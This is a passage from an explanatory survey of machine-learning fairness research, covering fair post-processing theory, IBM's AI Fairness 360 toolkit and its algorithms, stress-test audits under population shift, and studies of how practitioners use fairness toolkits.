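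The theorem shows that suitable ideal data exist, but not that they describe real people. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that many ideal datasets can qualify, and suggest choosing the one closest to the observed data. But the construction starts from the fair classifier and finds data that suit it, so fairness and accuracy agree by design. In the exam example, the only correction is to lower the scores of unqualified people in the disadvantaged group, which is hard to interpret as undoing a past disadvantage. The labels are assumed to be correct, so the 15.9% of unqualified people who pass really are unqualified. A bank lending to such people would bear the cost of their defaults, whatever the classifier's error on ideal data.

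The paper's more practical result is that a new feature improves the separation in a group if and only if it provides information about the outcome that the existing features do not. If the disadvantaged group took a second, independent test on which qualified people averaged one point more than unqualified people, the group's lowest possible error would fall from 6.7% to about 5.7%. One objection is that extra tests burden people who are already disadvantaged. Dutta and colleagues reply that applicants for jobs or loans often want a chance to provide more evidence, and that an institution can collect the feature from everyone. A. Feder Cooper, Ellen Abrams and Na Na, in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021), criticised work on the trade-off for assuming, often without examination, that collecting more data on marginalized people is a reasonable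 remedy.

### New populations, readable rules and text

*Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes* (2019), by Amanda Coston, Wei and colleagues, addresses models that are used on a different population from the one that supplied their training data. FST takes the term "mean score parity" from this paper. An insurer entering a new market, for example, has outcomes only for its existing customers, and may know the protected attribute in only one of the two populations. The paper proposes two ways of weighting the training records so that they resemble the new population and the groups' average scores are similar. Which one applies depends on which population lacks the attribute.

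*Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021; journal version 2023), by Connor Lawless, Wei and colleagues, builds fairness into training. Its classifiers are short, readable lists of conditions, such as "approve if income is high and there are no missed payments, or if the applicant has had the same job for ten years". An optimizer chooses the rules for accuracy while limiting their complexity and the differences in error rates between groups. There are too many possible rules to list, so the optimizer starts with a few and repeatedly adds ones that would improve the solution.

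In *Your fairness may vary*, the study of toxic-text classifiers mentioned earlier, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) examined more than a dozen language models on two English tasks. Changing the amount of training data or the random starting point could alter fairness more than accuracy, and model size explained little of the variation. A developer who picks a model by accuracy alone may therefore get a much less fair one, and a fairness result from a single training run is weak evidence.

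### Later work on post-processing

FST handles only outcomes with two values. Several later methods remove that restriction, including one that Wael Alghamdi, Calmon and colleagues published in 2022. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, by Xian, Yin and Zhao, derives the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve under statistical parity, for any number of groups and classes, if the classifier may use A and make random choices.

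In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) derived the best fair classifier for several classes when A is unavailable at decision time. For statistical parity, the classifier's correction to each class's probability has the same form as FST's μ, with a separate set of λs for each class. They also built an in-processing and a post-processing method, and proved that both approach the best possible balance of accuracy and fairness as the amount of data grows.

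Other recent authors still favour in-processing. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an overview, says that in-processing typically achieves the best balance, while post-processing is versatile and requires no retraining. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) reports that two in-processing methods tended to achieve better trade-offs than its own pre-processing method. These findings are compatible with the theory of Zhang and colleagues, because real datasets are limited and a base classifier's scores can be poor. In-processing can change what the classifier learns, whereas FST can only adjust the scores it is given.

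Post-processing can also widen gaps between groups. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a method from the open-source library Fairlearn that sets a different cutoff for each group. The eight evaluations ranged from criminal justice to education. The method narrowed the gap in approval rates in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where the gap had been above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 5 points. These counts are small, and two of the eight evaluations used the same law school data.

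All five failures among the large gaps became improvements when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the cutoffs on records not used to train the classifier. FST's standard version also fits its adjustment on the training data, so its results are worth checking on separate records, particularly for small groups.

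## AI Fairness 360 and Wei's part in it

In 2017, Calmon, Wei and their colleagues had to write their own version of LFR to compare it with optimized pre-processing. AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), which IBM released in 2018, makes such comparisons much easier. It is a free, open-source Python library that puts measures of bias and bias-reducing algorithms behind a common set of commands. In *AI Fairness 360*, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) described a first release with 71 metrics and nine algorithms. According to IBM Research's launch announcement, *Introducing AI Fairness 360*, staff in New York and India built the toolkit as a summer project.

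### From raw data to a fairer classifier

Everything in AIF360 works on a dataset object, which holds the features, labels and protected attributes of a set of records. To create one from a spreadsheet, the user specifies the role of each column, the favourable label and the "privileged" (historically advantaged) groups. A classifier's predictions form another dataset object, with the same features and new labels. Each algorithm also produces a new object with a link to the previous version, so a user can trace what changed.

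Some metrics need only one dataset, such as the difference in favourable labels between groups. Others compare true labels with predicted ones. For the bank example from the first section, with group 1 as the privileged group, the main metrics would be:

| Metric | Value | Value if the groups are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | −0.20 | 0 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.67 | 1 |
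| Equal opportunity difference | 0 | 0 |
| Average odds difference | −0.08 | 0 |

Equal opportunity difference is the gap in true positive rates between two groups. Average odds difference is the mean of that gap and the gap in false positive rates, and it can mislead because the two gaps can cancel out. If group 2's true positive rate were 10 points higher than group 1's and its false positive rate 10 points lower, the average would be zero even though equalized odds would fail. Many of the 71 metrics are differences or ratios of the same few rates, so the set is less varied than one would expect from its size.

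An explainer turns a metric into text or structured data. In the first release, it gave little more than the metric's definition, its ideal value and the numbers used to compute it. Bellamy and colleagues also described a possible later addition, a way to find where a gap is concentrated, for example among people aged 17 to 27 in the German Credit dataset.

The algorithms follow the conventions of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library. The "fit" command learns from a dataset, "transform" returns an edited dataset, and "predict" returns one with new labels. Reweighing, the simplest example, weights each combination of group and label by the share of records it would have if group and label were unrelated, divided by its actual share. In the bank example, favourable records in group 1 get a weight of 25%/30%, or 0.83, and those in group 2 get 25%/20%, or 1.25. With all records weighted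 this way, both groups have a favourable rate of 50%.

Bellamy and colleagues demonstrated this on the Adult dataset. In the training records, the share of women with high incomes was 19.7 percentage points below the share of men, and reweighing reduced the gap to almost nothing. The same weights reduced the gap in the test records from 20.2 points to 1.2. These figures describe the weighted data, not a classifier's predictions.

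The nine original algorithms cover all three stages at which someone can intervene:

| Stage | Algorithm | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Reweighing | Weights records so that label and group are unrelated |
| | Optimized pre-processing | Randomly edits features and labels |
| | Learning fair representations | Replaces features with a version that obscures group membership |
| | Disparate impact remover | Shifts features to make the groups' distributions similar |
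| In-processing | Adversarial debiasing | Trains a classifier against a second model that tries to guess the group from its predictions |
| | Prejudice remover | Adds a penalty for discrimination to the training objective |
| Post-processing | Equalized odds post-processing | Changes some decisions at random to equalize error rates |
| | Calibrated equalized odds | Pursues equal error rates using calibrated scores |
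| | Reject option classification | Near the cutoff, favours the unprivileged group |

Contributors have since added others. Ecosyste.ms' *aif360*, a profile of the code repository, reproduces installation notes that mention the reductions method, which Wei later compared with FST, and FairAdapt, which adjusts data using a causal model. The notes also mention inFairness, a package for individual fairness, and rich subgroup fairness, which considers many overlapping groups.

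### What Wei contributed

Wei's documented contribution to AIF360 is optimized pre-processing, a method he developed with four co-authors and that the toolkit includes as a class called OptimPreproc. He is not among the toolkit paper's 18 authors or the 19 team members IBM Research named at launch. OptimPreproc's fit command solves the optimization problem, and its transform command draws the edited records. The class requires CVXPY, a separate library for solving convex problems, and the user still has to supply the distortion penalties.

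Two of Wei's co-authors on the 2017 paper, Natesan Ramamurthy and Kush Varshney, also wrote the toolkit paper. It cites the 2017 paper a second time, as an example of using the distance between a person's original and edited records to measure individual fairness. AIF360 has a set of metrics for this.

It is unclear whether Wei wrote any of the toolkit's code. Ecosyste.ms names 30 of the 72 accounts that contributed code. He is not among them, but he could be one of the other 42, or someone else may have submitted code he wrote. Samuel Hoffman of IBM is by far the largest contributor, with 160 of the 358 commits, or recorded changes. The installation options don't list FST, but they list only components that need extra software, so the toolkit could still have included it.

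Wei has also helped publicise the toolkit. An undated notice from the Northeast Big Data Innovation Hub, *Academic Data Science Alliance (ADSA) Special Interest Group (SIG) Meeting*, invited researchers to discuss AIF360 and other IBM projects with him.

### The makers' own evaluation

Bellamy and colleagues tested all nine algorithms on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. They split each dataset at random 25 times, using 50% of the records for training, 20% for choosing cutoffs and 30% for testing. They chose the cutoffs to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases.

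On Adult, with race as the protected attribute, reweighing and optimized pre-processing made predictions considerably fairer with little loss of balanced accuracy. Reject option classification also improved fairness but reduced accuracy much more, and the two equalized-odds methods had little effect. On German Credit, reweighing and optimized pre-processing narrowed the gaps in the data less than on the other datasets, and results varied much more from split to split, probably because the dataset is small. Results on COMPAS were mixed, but reweighing and reject option classification looked best.

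This evaluation is weak evidence for optimized pre-processing because IBM ran it and two of the method's inventors were on the team. Islam and colleagues' independent test, described earlier, found a larger loss on Adult. Their figures imply that the method lowered balanced accuracy from about 0.74 to 0.66. Differences in set-up may explain why the two results differ. Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2025) warned in *Different Horses for Different Courses* that bias-reduction methods are sensitive to settings, random seeds and the choice of features, so a comparison in a single set-up can unfairly favour some of them.

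### Stress tests on altered populations

A bias-reduction method that works in one hospital may fail in another with different patients. Wei co-authored several papers on this problem with Karan Bhanot, then a doctoral student at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. *Stress-Testing Bias Mitigation Algorithms to Understand Fairness Vulnerabilities* (Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues, 2023) presents a "Fairness Auditor", which tests such methods on many synthetic versions of a dataset and reports how fairness and accuracy change.

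*Stress-testing Fairness Mitigation Techniques under Distribution Shift using Synthetic Data*, a 2022 workshop paper by the same researchers (Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues), explains the design and gives early results for reweighing. The auditor varies one group's share of the population from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points, and does the same for the share of people with a given outcome, which makes 81 scenarios. For each scenario, it rescales the number of people in each combination of group and outcome until the totals match the scenario's shares. It then fills each combination by drawing real records at random, allowing repeats.

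The rescaling preserves the odds ratio between group and outcome. If the overall share of favourable labels in the bank example falls from 50% to 20% and the groups stay the same size, the groups' rates become 26% and 14%. The disparate impact ratio then falls from 0.67 to 0.52, although the gap between the rates narrows from 20 points to 13. A change in the population can therefore make the same data look fairer by one measure and less fair by another.

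Bhanot and colleagues trained random forests on 70% of each synthetic dataset, tested them on the rest, and repeated this ten times. They considered a result fair if neither the true positive rates nor the false positive rates of the two groups differed by more than 0.1. The first dataset came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, and the task was to predict death within 30 days for Black and white patients. Reweighing met the limit in most scenarios but failed in some, such as when 30% of patients died and most were white.

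On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, reweighing failed in almost all cases. When the data had equal numbers of men and women, reweighing narrowed the gap if 10% to 70% of people had low incomes but widened it if 80% or 90% did. In the actual dataset, about 76% of people have low incomes, which is close to the point where reweighing stops helping.

This failure arose partly because reweighing is designed for statistical parity, while the researchers judged it by equalized odds. The test is still realistic, because a toolkit with dozens of metrics and several algorithms makes it easy to combine a method with a measure it was not designed for.

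The workshop experiments also trained and tested each model on the same altered population. In *Adversarial Auditing of Machine Learning Models under Compound Shift*, Bhanot, Wei and colleagues (2023) instead trained one model on the original population and altered only the test data. They replaced the fixed grid with a search for the population on which the model performs worst. In 81 attempts on the intensive-care data, two of three search algorithms found worse failures than the grid or random sampling. In one of these failures, balanced accuracy was 0.54, barely better than guessing, and the equalized-odds gap was 0.39.

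Both kinds of audit assume that people in the same group with the same outcome have similar features everywhere. Those features may differ at a new hospital too, for example because it admits sicker patients, so a model that passes the audit might not be fair there.

### Upkeep and use

On 22 September 2020, LF AI (2020), the Linux Foundation's body for open-source AI, announced that it had accepted AIF360 and two other IBM toolkits as "incubation" projects. The aim was for a wider community to govern them instead of a single company. By then AIF360 also had an interface for R, a language popular with statisticians, and a version compatible with scikit-learn.

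People still download AIF360, but its developers now do little to maintain it. Ecosyste.ms recorded 21,647 downloads in a month from Python's main package index in about September 2025, though that figure can include repeated automatic installations. Around the middle of 2025, the site counted only two commits in the previous year. The maintainers had accepted one of the nine changes proposed over a similar period. The installation notes list support for Python 3.8 to 3.11. Python 3.11 came out in 2022, and three newer versions had followed by October 2025, so a new user may need to install an older version of Python to run the toolkit.

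Downloads don't show whether a bank or court changed any decisions because of AIF360. In LF AI's announcement, an IBM vice president said the company's fairness tools were helping developers address bias, but gave no example. The clearest evidence of attempted use is from a survey, where one practitioner reported difficulty applying AIF360 to many of their models because those models did not make yes-or-no predictions.

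### How practitioners used fairness toolkits

That survey was part of a 2022 study by Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*. The researchers also watched 11 practitioners, all of whom had encountered fairness problems at work, use AIF360 and Fairlearn for the first time. Before the session, each practitioner built a model to decide which students needed tutoring, using about 650 records from Portuguese secondary schools. They then spent about half an hour exploring the toolkits while thinking aloud, and chose one to apply to their model.

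Nine of the 11 identified sex as a sensitive feature, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. None of the seven considered whether other features could reveal the same information. Most participants copied code from the examples, and only one tried to think through the consequences of choosing a particular metric or sensitive feature.

The software also influenced how participants framed the problem. Seven had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, and five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. A school that has to rank students by how much help they need could lose useful information by making this switch.

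Participants valued AIF360 for its references and well-organised code, but several wanted charts they could show to colleagues, which Fairlearn provided at the time. The survey had 56 usable responses, although as few as 21 people answered some questions. Thirty-two of 39 respondents said they would explore a toolkit to learn about fairness concepts, and 14 of 24 said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for handling fairness.

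This was a small study of people working under time pressure with unfamiliar software, and the researchers recruited many of them through personal contacts. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how common these mistakes are, but they show that people with several years of programming experience can make basic errors even when using a fairness toolkit.

### Edits that practitioners can explain

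Practitioners often complain that bias-reduction methods are opaque and ignore workplace constraints. *Add-Remove-or-Relabel* (Richardson, Sattigeri and colleagues, 2023), on which Wei is the third of seven authors, aims to address both complaints. It divides practitioners into four types and suggests edits to the training data for each.

| Practitioner | Situation | Suggested edits |
|---|---|---|
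| Free-range | Full access and few rules | Any |
| Protocol | Full access, but rules forbid changes such as deletion or relabelling | Duplicate or add records |
| Data-limited | Access to the model and its training data, but no new data | Duplicate or relabel records |
| Auditing | Can only query the model | Add records |

To choose which records to edit, the method estimates how much the gap between groups would change if each record counted slightly more in training. Retraining the model for every record would take too long, so it uses an influence function:

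I(z) = −∇M · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here z is a training record, L is the model's loss (its error on that record), and M is the gap between groups on separate data. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The term −H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the model's parameters would move if z counted more, and ∇M converts that movement into a change in the gap. A record with a large positive value widens the gap, and one with a large negative value narrows it.

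The practitioner can then delete or relabel records that widen the gap, duplicate ones that narrow it, or add new ones that are likely to narrow it. They can also take a record that widens the gap, find the closest record to it with the opposite label, and duplicate that one.

Richardson and colleagues tested these edits with logistic regression on Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of more than 20,000 law students, using four fairness measures. Deleting the records that widened the gap gave the best results overall, although the best edit varied by dataset. Making all the edits at once often required fewer changes and preserved more accuracy than repeatedly editing and retraining, but it brought the gap close to zero less reliably. The new methods generally left smaller gaps than reweighing and two other existing methods.

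The version for auditors who can only query the model did not reduce the gaps consistently, so the method is least useful to these auditors, who have the fewest alternatives. The researchers used logistic regression because it let them calculate influence exactly, while larger models would require approximations.

Relabelling is also hard to justify because it assumes that records widening the gap may be mislabelled, when a correct label can widen the gap just as easily. The edits are simple to describe to a manager or regulator, but that doesn't make the edited data more accurate.

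### Whether toolkits reduce fairness to a metric

In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022), Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues objected that most bias-reduction algorithms ignore where the unfairness came from. In the bank example, reweighing assigns the same weights whether group 2's lower rate reflects a prejudiced loan officer or lower incomes. If the cause is lower incomes, the bank may wrongly conclude that it has solved the problem. In a poster about the project, they warned that applying such algorithms blindly "may hide the real problem by ensuring narrowly defined notions of fairness".

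Their alternative is to start with data treated as unbiased, introduce a known bias, apply an algorithm, and compare the predictions with the original labels. This shows which biases an algorithm can correct, but a bank would still have to work out which biases its real data contains.

Deng and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, raised a related concern about the "solutionism trap", the assumption that technology alone can solve a fairness problem. They suggested that toolkits should prompt users to consider whether to build a model at all.

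Early versions of AIF360's web demonstration asked users to choose a dataset, protected attributes and metrics, which overwhelmed even people familiar with AI. The designers reduced the first step to choosing one of three datasets, and added colour-coded ranges showing which values count as fair. The ranges made the results easier to read, but they also encourage people to treat fairness as a score they have to pass.

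AIF360's makers accept much of the criticism. Bellamy and colleagues wrote that its metrics and algorithms "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations". They said the toolkit addresses how benefits are distributed but not, for example, compensation for past harm, and that choosing a metric requires knowledge of the subject. According to Deng and colleagues, IBM also advises using AIF360 only for allocating resources or assessing risk where the protected attributes are well defined. These limits are sensible, but a user who copies the example code may never read them.
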